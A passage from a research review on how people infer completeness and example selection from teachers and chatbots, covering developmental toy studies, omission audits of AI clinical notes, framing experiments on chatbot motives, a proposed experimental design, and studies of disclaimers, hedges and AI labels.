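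A later study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025), also gave preschoolers a toy with four functions. Teaching language limited what they discovered only when an adult had also demonstrated one of the functions. If adults respond to chatbots the same way, an encouraging, tutor-like tone would not by itself make an answer seem complete. The user would also need to see a selection of items that a helpful source could have added to.

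### How much the teacher usually shows

Children might have kept squeaking the toy because they thought the squeaker was important, not because they thought there was nothing else to find. In *That'll Teach 'em*, Bass, Shafto and Bonawitz pointed out that time spent playing is consistent with both explanations, and asked adults about each one directly.

The 150 participants watched videos of three adults teaching children about a toy with four working buttons. One adult showed the child every function, one showed a single function and encouraged the child to look for more, and one showed none. The children learned or discovered all the functions in every case, so none of the adults seemed a worse teacher. Participants then imagined that the last adult they had watched showed them one function of a new toy, and estimated how many functions the toy had.

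| What the adult had shown before | Average estimate for the new toy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.92 |
| One function | 4.20 |
| Nothing | 5.72 |

Another 50 people, who saw no videos, thought a typical toy had about 3.2 functions. A single demonstration therefore lowered the estimate when the demonstrator usually showed everything, and raised it when the demonstrator usually held back. Participants may partly have assumed that the new toy resembled the old one, which could explain why the middle group answered about four. This does not explain why the groups differed, because everyone had seen the same old toy.

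Expectations about the teacher had a weaker effect on how important the demonstrated function seemed. In a second experiment, another 150 people rated its importance from 0 to 8, giving an average of 4.56 when the adult usually showed everything and 5.52 when the adult usually showed nothing. People can thus assume that one teacher has shown nearly all the functions, while another giving the same demonstration has picked out an important one.

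This experiment is the strongest evidence that adults infer whether a list is complete, because the researchers asked participants how many functions remained instead of inferring their beliefs from behaviour. It also shows that a chatbot user would need to know how complete the assistant's lists usually are. A list of five side effects is more likely to be complete if the assistant usually gives full lists than if it usually gives a handful. Participants could learn each adult's habits because they had seen all of the toy's functions, but a chatbot user rarely sees the full list that an answer was taken from.

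### Noticing that something is missing

When children know the full list, they hold omissions against the teacher. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) tested this with six- and seven-year-olds in *Sins of omission*. According to MIT News' *The whole truth*, some children explored a toy until they had found its four functions, while others explored a similar-looking toy that had only one. Each child then saw a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by demonstrating only the wind-up mechanism. Children rated the teacher as much less helpful if they knew it had left out three functions.

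Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, put that difference at 1.1 standard deviations and found it again with 28 children of the same age. Looking only at the first teacher each child rated, children gave an average of 14.75 on a scale from 0 to 20 to a teacher who demonstrated a toy's only function, and 8.57 to one who demonstrated one of a toy's four functions. Of the 22 children who explained their ratings, 17 mentioned how many functions the teacher had shown or how complete the lesson was.

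In the 2014 study, the teacher then brought out another toy, which had four functions, and demonstrated one. Six-year-olds explored it more broadly if they already knew that this teacher had left things out before. Like the adults in the video experiment, they had learned how much they could conclude from what the teacher didn't show.

Four- and five-year-olds had more trouble. In Gweon and Asaba's second experiment, 64 children rated both kinds of teacher. Those who saw the incomplete lesson first gave its teacher 15.44 on average, and those who saw the complete lesson first gave its teacher 16.95, a difference that was not reliable. But after seeing a complete lesson, five-year-olds gave the teacher of the incomplete one only 10.31. The children seem to have needed an example of what the teacher could have done.

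Yet children of about this age had drawn conclusions from a teacher's silence in the museum. Assuming that an informant has covered everything may be easier than noticing that they haven't, although the studies used different tasks. Chatbot users are also worse placed to notice omissions than these children, who had explored the toy or watched someone else explore it before the lesson. People who ask for a list of side effects usually don't already know what should be on it.

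### When silence is evidence

A missing item is evidence that there is nothing to mention only if the speaker would probably have mentioned the item if there were one. To do so, the speaker must know about it, think it relevant and be willing to say it.

Take the five side effects. Let p be the user's belief, before reading the answer, that there is a sixth side effect worth knowing about. Let m be the chance that the assistant would have included it if it existed. Assuming that the assistant doesn't make side effects up, the user's belief after seeing only five should be

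p × (1 − m) ÷ (p × (1 − m) + 1 − p)

The table starts from an even chance of a sixth side effect, so p is 0.5.

| What the user believes about the assistant | Chance it would have mentioned a sixth, m | Belief in a sixth after seeing five |
|---|---|---|
| It always stops at five | 0 | 0.50 |
| It mentions a sixth half the time | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| It is 90% likely to meet each of the three conditions | 0.73 | 0.21 |
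| It almost always lists everything that matters | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The 0.73 comes from multiplying three probabilities of 0.9, one for each step: the assistant has information about the side effect, rates it as relevant and includes it in the answer. Although each step rarely fails, the user still faces about a one-in-five chance that something is missing. A user who wrongly trusted the assistant to list everything would put that chance at one in twenty.

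The starting belief matters too. Someone who has read the leaflets that come with medicines might be 90% sure, before asking, that a drug has a sixth side effect. If the most thorough assistant in the table then lists five, they should still think there is a 31% chance of a sixth.

A list can be better evidence about whether a particular item was left out than about whether anything was. Suppose a user knows that a medicine has five other side effects and thinks there is a 50% chance that it also causes headaches. If the assistant always names five side effects at random, it would leave headaches out of a list drawn from six one time in six. After seeing the other five, the user should put the chance that the medicine causes headaches at 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 1), or about 14%. But if the assistant names the five most common side effects and headaches would be the rarest, it would leave them out either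 way, so the chance stays at 50%.

Completeness also depends on what the list is for. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (2026) describes several theories of communication that all predict that listeners routinely assume speakers are informative enough. An answer can be informative enough without being exhaustive. A user who asks whether they can drive after taking a medicine may reasonably conclude that any side effects the answer leaves out don't affect driving, but they would be wrong to conclude that the answer lists every side effect. Both conclusions treat the answer as complete, so a researcher who only asks whether it was "complete" can't tell which one the user has drawn.

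### Explaining an omission

When people know that something was left out, they judge some omissions more harshly than others. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, 2017), 34 preschoolers watched five teachers who differed in how much they knew about a toy and how much they taught. The children were more forgiving of a teacher who left out functions she didn't know about than of one who left out functions she knew, but they still rated the less knowledgeable teacher below the one who knew and taught everything. They also rated teachers lower for leaving out more functions, but not for leaving out the more interesting ones. Adults in *Not by number alone* (Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, 2015) considered what the teacher knew, how much the teacher taught and how valuable it was.

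In the refrigerator experiment in *Pragmatics and social meaning*, Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou (2020) asked 126 adults to write down why a student had mentioned the bananas and apples, but not the pears, to a friend who wanted a snack. All the participants saw the same photograph of the student, but she was described either as Emma from Boston or as Yuqi from China, who had a strong Chinese accent.

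| Explanation | Emma, native speaker | Yuqi, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Unable: trouble with the language | 8% | 41% |
| Unable: did not see, recognize or remember the pears | 32% | 35% |
| Unwilling: wanted to deceive | 27% | 13% |
| Unwilling: being polite, saving face or another reason | 33% | 11% |

Participants cited inability in 76% of their explanations for Yuqi and 40% for Emma, and nearly all of the difference came from explanations that cited trouble with the language. Participants thought the two women were about equally likely to have overlooked or forgotten the pears.

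How people explain an omission affects what they do next. In later experiments, Fairchild and colleagues found that people were more willing to give a second chance to a teacher who had left out information if the teacher was a non-native speaker, presumably because the omission seemed less deliberate. Users might likewise keep using a chatbot if they put its omission down to a limitation, but stop if they suspected the company of hiding something.

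It isn't obvious how people would explain an AI's omission. The most common excuse for Yuqi is not knowing the word for pears, but people would hardly think that of a fluent chatbot. They might think that it lacked the information, that it overlooked something it could have produced, or that its developers had told it to keep answers short or avoid a subject. Wu and Cai conjecture that people trust a language model's wording more than its facts, which would favour the first of these explanations, but nobody has tested the conjecture on omissions like these.

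Users who thought any of these explanations likely from the start would have little reason to infer that an answer is complete. A speaker might mention only the bananas and apples because they can't name the pears or because they want to keep the pears for themselves. A notice that an answer may be partial would work by making users doubt whether the assistant was able or willing to say everything.

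However, the refrigerator experiment did not measure that inference. Participants could see the pears in the picture, so they were explaining an omission they already knew about. Only the friend, who couldn't see inside, might have concluded there were no pears. A study that showed people a chatbot's incomplete answer alongside the full one would have the same limitation. It would show whom they blamed, but not what they would have believed if they had seen only the incomplete answer.

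### What AI-written notes leave out

Several companies sell software that drafts clinical notes by listening to doctors and patients. Researchers can check these notes for omissions by comparing them with transcripts of the consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three earlier audits of such notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a note left something out.

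A companion study by the same group gives a better idea of how many notes are affected. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three products and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes they examined. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information, so the figure covers mistakes as well as omissions.

Notes by human clinicians have gaps too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one collection, 56% of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts. But the researchers acknowledge that a short note can properly leave out things that came up in the consultation, and they held these notes to a stricter standard than doctors normally would. So the figures don't show whether AI notes are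 more or less complete than human ones.

These audits measured omissions. They don't show whether a doctor who reads a note that doesn't mention allergies concludes that the patient has none. Even doctors who do conclude this may simply expect medical records to list any allergies, without treating the software as a helpful teacher.

Some evidence suggests that doctors can notice omissions when they are checking for errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which reviewing physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. This may not hold for a colleague who opens the note a month later to find out what happened, since that colleague isn't looking for faults.

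AI models that check the notes are much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and had AI judges score both. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's setup. When the flawed note lacked a fact, they scored it lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

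The researchers think a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to examine. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even the version that caught the most flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine. The researchers gave 14 models an original text and a copy with pieces removed, and asked what was missing. The best model scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed gaps and false alarms. Three of the models did far better at finding inserted text. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap, but ordinary answers have no such markers. The 14 models date from the first half of 2025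 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A user unsure whether a list is complete may well ask the assistant, "Is that everything?" These results are a reason not to rely heavily on a yes, although checking a note against a transcript is a different task from recalling what a medicine can do. Asking "Can it cause headaches?" may be safer because it gives the assistant a specific claim to check, but it helps only users who already have headaches in mind.

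### Stopping, noticing and believing

In the toy experiments, the adults who estimated how many functions a toy had were judging human teachers. The audits of clinical notes counted omissions by AI without asking what readers believed. We can conclude from these studies that AI omissions mislead people only if we assume that users see an assistant as the kind of teacher who usually shows everything. Gweon, Fan and Kim want machines to teach as people do, and they argue that this will also require studies of how people reason about machine minds.

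The reference game comes closer to measuring the inference. In it, listeners infer less from messages the speaker could have sent but didn't when the speaker is ChatGPT than when it is an adult. If the same is true of lists, people should be less likely to treat an AI's list as complete than a person's.

But people who don't think about what a speaker left out will look different in the two tasks. In the reference game, a listener who never considers the unsent message splits the points evenly and seems not to trust the speaker's choice. A user who reads five side effects and never considers a sixth seems to trust that the list is complete, though neither person has concluded anything from what was left out.

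Stopping after one answer is weak evidence that a user thinks the answer is complete. They may stop because they have what they need, are busy, or don't think looking further is worth the trouble. Suppose a chatbot lists a medicine's side effects. Checking the leaflet would take two minutes, and finding another side effect would be worth ten minutes of the user's time. They should check if they think the chance of finding one is above 20%, and stop if it is below. Two users who are equally unsure about the list can behave differently because one has a more serious condition, and so more to gain from checking.

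Ratings of how complete an answer seems have a different weakness, because people may rate an answer highly for being long, well organized or relevant to their question. The toy experiment asked a better question, which was how many functions there were. Researchers could similarly show users an assistant's list of five side effects of a medicine, ask how many more they think it has, and compare their answers with those of people told only that the medicine has at least five.

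The researchers could also let both groups consult the leaflet at a small cost. If users take the assistant's list as complete, they should give lower estimates than the comparison group and open the leaflet less often. If users don't think about what is missing, they may skip the leaflet but give similar estimates when asked. To find out whether experience matters, the researchers could first show some users several of the assistant's lists next to the full leaflets. A user who had seen the assistant leave out half the side effects three times in a row should expect it to do so again.

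## Telling people whether an AI chose its examples or drew them at random

Framing experiments show everyone the same example, such as a red mushroom, but tell one group that the informant chose it to teach them and another that the informant drew it at random. People are randomly assigned to the groups, which makes the groups' prior beliefs alike on average. Any difference in what they conclude should therefore come from what they assume about how the example was selected.

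Psychologists have told people whether a human informant chose examples or drew them at random, as in the widget experiment and the rectangle game. No published study appears to have done this with an AI. The nearest experiments changed something else, such as the examples themselves or the AI's supposed motives. For instance, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) used examples to explain an AI to people, with a final sample of 631. Some participants saw helpful examples and others saw random ones. Because the examples differed, people could have learned more from one set than the other, whatever they believed about how the examples were picked.

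### Assistants that really were unhelpful

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the researchers varied whether the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how far people still followed the AI.

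When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, so participants had little to check the assistant's arguments against.

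People in the rectangle game also needed to see the answers before they adjusted to an unhelpful informant. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so their assumptions about an assistant's examples probably depend more on their initial beliefs than on how it has behaved. Participants who talked with an AI also tended to rely heavily on it in early conversations and to lose trust only after evidence of mistakes. That resembles a default expectation of help, though arguing for a false answer is different from choosing a true example that teaches little.

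In another of these experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the human advisers wrote their own arguments, so the gap may come from differences in the messages, from participants' beliefs about people and AI, or from both. Only a comparison with identical messages could separate these explanations.

### A computer presented as a collaborator

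Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Audience Design and Egocentrism in Reference Production during Human-Computer Dialogue*, changed what people believed about a computer's role, using a game in which a speaker describes an object on a grid so that a partner can pick it out. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes the game in detail. Both players can see some squares on the five-by-five grid, but only one player can see others. Suppose the speaker has to describe a small bone. If both players can see a larger bone, the speaker should say "the small bone". If only the speaker can see the larger one, "the bone" is enough, and adding "small" suggests that the speaker has lost track of what the partner sees.

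According to Mayn and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to consider their partner's view when the partner was a human than when it was a computer. The difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the computer was a collaborator with a shared goal, separate from the system running the experiment. The research team's announcement, *IJHCS article published!* (2023), describes this as a contrast between seeing the computer as a tool and as a dialogue partner.

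A few words about a computer's role can evidently change how people treat it. But the new description changed two things at once. People may have responded to the shared goal, or they may have found it easier to imagine what the computer could see once they thought of it as separate from the screen. The participants were also speaking rather than interpreting, and someone who considers what a computer can see doesn't necessarily assume that the computer considers what they know.

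Jacka and colleagues later used the same game with 56 people, whose data they analysed to test whether a computer voice that says "uh" and "um" affects how people speak to it. The odds that a speaker said "small" were about twice as high when both players could see the larger object as when only the speaker could. The estimates they took from the 2023 study imply odds about eight times as high. Speakers in the later study therefore seem to have made less allowance for the computer's view, although the estimate is uncertain. The study had no human partner and didn't compare a tool with a collaborator, so it isn't a replication of the 2023 result.

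### One chatbot, three motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) came closer to telling people why an AI gives the answers it does. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them.

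About half the participants used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3. The rest used a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The table gives the GPT-3 group's average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about the GPT-3 chatbot | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
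| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| It tried to get to know me | 2.93 | 3.04 | 3.96 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance, but those in the other rows are unlikely to be. The third statement is the most relevant to teaching, because a teacher has to find out what the learner needs. People who heard that the chatbot cared about them were more inclined to think it had tried to find out what they needed.

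The descriptions made no such difference to how people rated ELIZA. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people rated its trustworthiness between 1.83 and 2.02 whatever they had heard about its motives. People may need to see some support in a system's behavior before they believe that it means well.

MIT News reports that 88% of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and 44% of those told that it was manipulative. This fits the helpful bias in the rectangle game, but people also had reason to doubt that a mental health chatbot was malicious after it had behaved pleasantly for half an hour.

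In the study, people who thought the chatbot cared wrote more positively, and it replied more positively in turn. Because the conversations differed, this wasn't strictly a framing experiment, and some of the difference in ratings could come from better conversations. Every group was also told something about the chatbot's motives, so we can't tell from the results which description comes closest to what people assume when they are told nothing. Neither this comparison nor the one between a tool and a collaborator seems to have a published replication with a current assistant.

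An assistant's motives also don't determine how it picks examples. A caring assistant could draw one at random, and a manipulative one could choose an excellent example to win the user's trust. To study the pedagogical assumption, researchers have to vary what they tell people about how the examples were picked while keeping the description of the assistant's motives the same.

### A direct test

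The mushroom problem could be used to test this. Participants see a basket of four red and eight brown mushrooms and learn that a coin flip has decided whether a warning covers only the red ones or all twelve. They then see one red mushroom that the warning covers and say how likely it is that the warning covers only the red ones.

There would be two factors. The source of the example is either a person or an AI assistant, and the researchers give one of three explanations of how the source picked it:

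- The source knew the rule and chose the mushroom to help the participant work it out.
- The source drew the mushroom at random from those the warning covers.
- The source picked a mushroom from the basket blindly, then looked up whether the warning covers it.

This makes six groups. People in a seventh group hear only that the example came from an AI assistant. An eighth group, told only that the example came from a person, would help show whether any default assumption is specific to AI.

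If people believe the explanations and their reasoning matches the model, they should give the narrow rule a probability of 0.9 when the source chose the mushroom to teach, 0.75 when it drew the mushroom from the covered ones and 0.5 when it picked blindly. These figures should be the same whether the source is a person or an AI. There is no prediction for the group given no explanation, because the experiment would test how that group answers.

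No other split of twelve mushrooms into two colours would separate the predictions for teaching and for a random draw from the category more than this basket does. One example also works better than two, because if the source drew a covered mushroom at random, put it back and drew again, two red mushrooms would raise the justified belief to 0.9, the same as a single mushroom from a teacher.

Participants in every group with an AI should hear that the assistant is there to help them. If it drew its examples at random, they should also hear that the researchers told it to. Otherwise people might think worse of the assistant for not bothering to choose, and the experiment would again be testing what they believe about its motives.

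### How to read the answers

The table shows the average answers to expect if everybody treated the AI in the same way.

| How people treat the AI's example | Told "chosen to teach" | Told "drawn from the covered ones" | Told "picked blindly" | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the explanation, and assume teaching without one | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Use the explanation, and assume a random covered mushroom without one | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
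| Assume teaching whatever they hear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Never consider how the AI picked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubt that an AI can choose to teach | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Two results are needed as evidence that people assume by default that an AI chose its examples to teach. The AI group given no explanation must answer like the group told "chosen to teach", and the group told "drawn from the covered ones" must give lower answers. If all the groups answer alike, the results don't show what people assume by default.

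If people answer the same whether they hear that the AI chose the mushroom or drew it at random from the covered ones, they may be ignoring the stated process. They may see purpose in every example, which would put both groups near 0.9, or not think about the picking at all, which would put both near 0.5. If both groups are instead near 0.75 and the group told "picked blindly" is near 0.5, people have taken the explanations into account but don't think that an AI's choice tells them more than a random draw. The groups with a human source would help to confirm this. If people distinguish between a person's choice and a person's random draw, but not between an AI's choice and an AI's random draw, they understand the difference and don't believe it applies to the machine.

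If people gave lower answers for the AI than for the person in every condition, the result would need a different explanation, because it shouldn't matter who picks the examples when they are picked blindly. A gap in that condition would suggest that people doubt the AI's labels or put less thought into its messages, as may have happened in the reference game with ChatGPT.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If five people in eight assumed the examples were chosen to teach and answered 0.9, while the other three never considered how the examples were picked and answered 0.5, the average would be 0.75, the same as if everyone had assumed a random draw from the covered mushrooms. The researchers would need to look at the spread of individual answers and ask participants to explain them.

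As in the reference game, an even split is hard to interpret, even when it comes from one person. Someone who answers 0.5 might believe the AI picked blindly, think it names red mushrooms out of habit, or not have thought about how it picked.

### Whether people believe the explanation

Some people in the rectangle game passed a quiz on the cover story and still described their informant differently at the end.

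Doubts on the same scale would badly weaken the mushroom test. Suppose belief matched the proportions in Alister and colleagues' first experiment, so that 82% of people told "chosen to teach" and 64% of those told "drawn from the covered ones" believed the explanation, and suppose the doubters in each group believed the other group's explanation instead. The first group would average 0.87 and the second 0.80, so the gap would shrink from 15 points out of 100 to about 7. In the reference game, individuals' averages for the target had a standard deviation of about 18 points for ChatGPT and 21 for the adult. With a standard deviation of 20, researchers would need about 28 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap, but more than 130 per group to detect the smaller one.

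Showing that two groups match takes more care than showing that they differ. Suppose the true average was 0.75 for people who weren't told how the AI chose its examples, and 0.9 for people told that it chose them to teach. A small experiment could easily find no significant difference between the groups. To conclude that people assume teaching by default, researchers would have to estimate the first group's average precisely enough to rule out 0.75.

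Making the explanations true would make them more believable and avoid lying to participants. For each participant, the researchers could flip the coin, have a person or a real assistant produce an example in the stated way, and then analyse only the participants who received a red mushroom. This would make the study more expensive, because two thirds of the people in the groups with blind picking would see a brown mushroom and be left out of the analysis.

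### Attention and prior beliefs

A participant who skims the explanation will answer like someone who read it and ignored it. A quiz beforehand can catch some of these people, but it also shows everyone that the explanation matters, which an ordinary chatbot conversation doesn't do. Researchers should ask how the source picked the mushroom only after participants have answered, since asking earlier could prompt reasoning they wouldn't otherwise have done. Researchers should also report the results for everybody, not only for those who recalled the explanation correctly. People who remember it may be better at this kind of reasoning, so leaving out the others could make the groups differ in ability as well as in what they heard.

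In the mushroom test, it is safer to give each person only one explanation. Someone who reads "chosen to teach" and then "drawn at random" can see what the researchers are comparing, and may answer differently because they think they should. Giving every participant several versions would require fewer people. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used such a design in one study, in which 303 people each saw an AI predictor, a human expert and no predictor across three stories about decisions.

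People's existing beliefs about mushrooms could also matter. Many associate red ones with poison and may expect a warning to cover only those. Suppose a participant starts out 80% sure of the narrow rule and thinks a teacher would know this. The participant should stay at 80% if the examples were picked blindly, but rise to 92% if they were drawn at random from the covered mushrooms and to 99% if a teacher chose them. The gap between the last two is then about 7 points instead of 15, even though the participant has used the explanation correctly.

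The coin flip is meant to prevent this, but people may not take it as seriously as the researchers intend. Tokens in two colours with no obvious meaning would work better than mushrooms, and the researchers could switch the colours for half the participants. A separate group could estimate the chance of the narrow rule without seeing any example. If their average is far from 0.5, the predictions of 0.9 and 0.75 no longer apply, and the researchers would have to recalculate them from that average.

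## Disclaimers, AI labels and notices that an answer is one of many

An experimenter can tell people exactly how an informant picked an example. Chatbot users rarely get such an explanation, but they often see some kind of notice. A disclaimer warns that the answer may be wrong. An AI label identifies the author as a machine. A sampling disclosure is a notice or display showing that the system could have answered the same question differently.

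Only a sampling disclosure is about how the answer was selected, though the other notices may still affect what people infer. In the mushroom problem, a user who thinks a teacher chose the red mushroom gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.9. Suppose the user then takes a disclaimer to mean that one time in ten the assistant doesn't know the rule and names a random mushroom from the basket. The probability should fall only to 0.88. If the user instead learns from a notice that the assistant drew the mushroom at random from those the rule covers, it should fall to 0.75.

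An AI label gives users no information about how the machine chooses its answers, so its effect depends on what they already believe about AI assistants.

### Standing disclaimers

*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* quotes a notice that appeared under ChatGPT's input box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The same notice accompanies every answer, so it can't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. At most, it can make people more cautious in general. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a randomized trial of such warnings in clinical decision-making.

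A disclaimer might even make people more trusting. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, some of which had a disclaimer at the top or the end. In written comments, some participants took the disclaimer on the paragraphs about AI as a sign of honesty, and one reported feeling more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

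Grice's account of conversation suggests that a speaker who admits to making mistakes gives listeners a reason to doubt what they say, but also seems more cooperative. A listener could then be less sure that each item on a list is correct and more sure that the speaker meant the list to be useful.

The study is too small to show how common this reaction is. Its main measure, how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them, is also hard to interpret, because people gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one. Todkar found no significant difference in these ratings between the disclaimer's positions.

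*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for a standing disclaimer. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice. For one group, they added a reminder to check the advice and adapt it, because the chatbot might not know the user's full situation.

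On the logic questions, the reminder improved the balance between following good and bad advice. On the jar task, people gave the advice less weight but became no better at judging when to follow it. Final scores on both tasks didn't differ significantly between people who got the reminder and those who didn't.

The wording of this disclaimer matters for the pedagogical assumption because a teacher has to know what the learner needs, and the disclaimer gave people a reason to doubt that the chatbot did. An ordinary warning about mistakes doesn't give them that reason. But Bo and colleagues measured only whether people took the advice, so their results don't show whether the disclaimer changed how people thought the chatbot had selected its content.

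In another group, the researchers highlighted uncertain words in the advice. They coloured a word strong red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was below about 61%. This came close to a sampling disclosure, since the model would usually have chosen a different word in place of a red one. However, participants learned only that the colours marked uncertainty, not how the researchers had calculated it. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance of the three changes tested, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice.

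### Uncertainty stated in the answer

A system can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the answers shown were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could also use other sources.

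| What participants saw | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly | Confidence in the system's answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges had significant effects on all three measures, while the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that accuracy improved because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Because the system was wrong half the time, disagreeing with it more often without regard to which answers were wrong would not have improved accuracy.

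The researchers had placed the hedges without regard to accuracy, so the hedges were no guide to which answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, people did about as well on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). The hedges may have made people more careful throughout. But hedging some answers makes the others more convincing to users like one participant, who reported clicking on the links when the AI didn't seem confident and mostly assuming it was correct when it did.

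None of this shows what people think an answer has left out, because the answers were "yes" or "no", which have no missing items. Stated uncertainty could still make users less likely to infer that a list is complete, by making them doubt what the assistant knows. In the side-effects example, a user who was 90% confident in each of the three steps behind the list put the chance of a missing sixth item at 21%. If a hedge lowers their confidence in the first step, the assistant's knowledge, to 60%, that chance rises to 34%.

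A hedge that improves decisions can also make people less inclined to use a system again. On average, people who saw first-person hedges rated their inclination to do so at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. Companies competing for users therefore have a reason to leave warnings out.

There are signs that AI companies are dropping disclaimers from their chatbots' answers to medical questions. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the experiment on a chatbot's supposed motives, who suggests that companies may be doing this to win more trust in their products. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes the same trend. A general notice under the input box doesn't replace a warning in a medical answer, because it is the same whether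 the user asks about a drug or a recipe.

### Labels that identify an AI as the author

An AI label on persuasive text seems to change very little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

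Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. With the AI label, it rose by 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more than with no label, and neither difference was significant. The 95% confidence intervals include differences of nearly three points between the AI and human labels, and about two points between the AI label and none. Most people believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, the word "expert" may have made people think better of the AI, and a plain label might lead to a smaller rise in support.

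Persuasive messages are selective by design, so they are good material for studying omissions. Readers who thought the author had covered everything important would conclude that there are few good arguments against the policy. Gallegos and colleagues asked about support, confidence, accuracy and willingness to share. They could have tested whether readers assumed the message was complete by asking how many strong arguments it had left out.

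Labels have a clearer effect when the question is whether something happened. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-made image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. Labels reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.21 of a standard deviation in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A label stating only that the image was AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 in the first experiment, about half as much as one describing the image as manipulated. The AI-generated label did not make people significantly less willing to share the post in either experiment.

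People apparently use a label to guess how content was made. Wittenberg and colleagues describe earlier research in which an "AI-generated" label on news headlines lowered perceived accuracy even for true stories, because readers assumed that an AI had made up the whole story. If readers make guesses like this, a label could also change what they assume about how an answer was selected, and the direction of the change would depend on what they imagine the machine does.

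For judgments of what is typical, the important contrast is between an AI-made picture and a photograph. A photograph of an accountant records a real person, so six photographs are at least some kind of sample of accountants. An AI label removes that reason to learn from the pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues' comparison between an AI and an artist couldn't test this, because artists' pictures don't have to show real people either. A better test would be to tell one group that the same six pictures were photographs.

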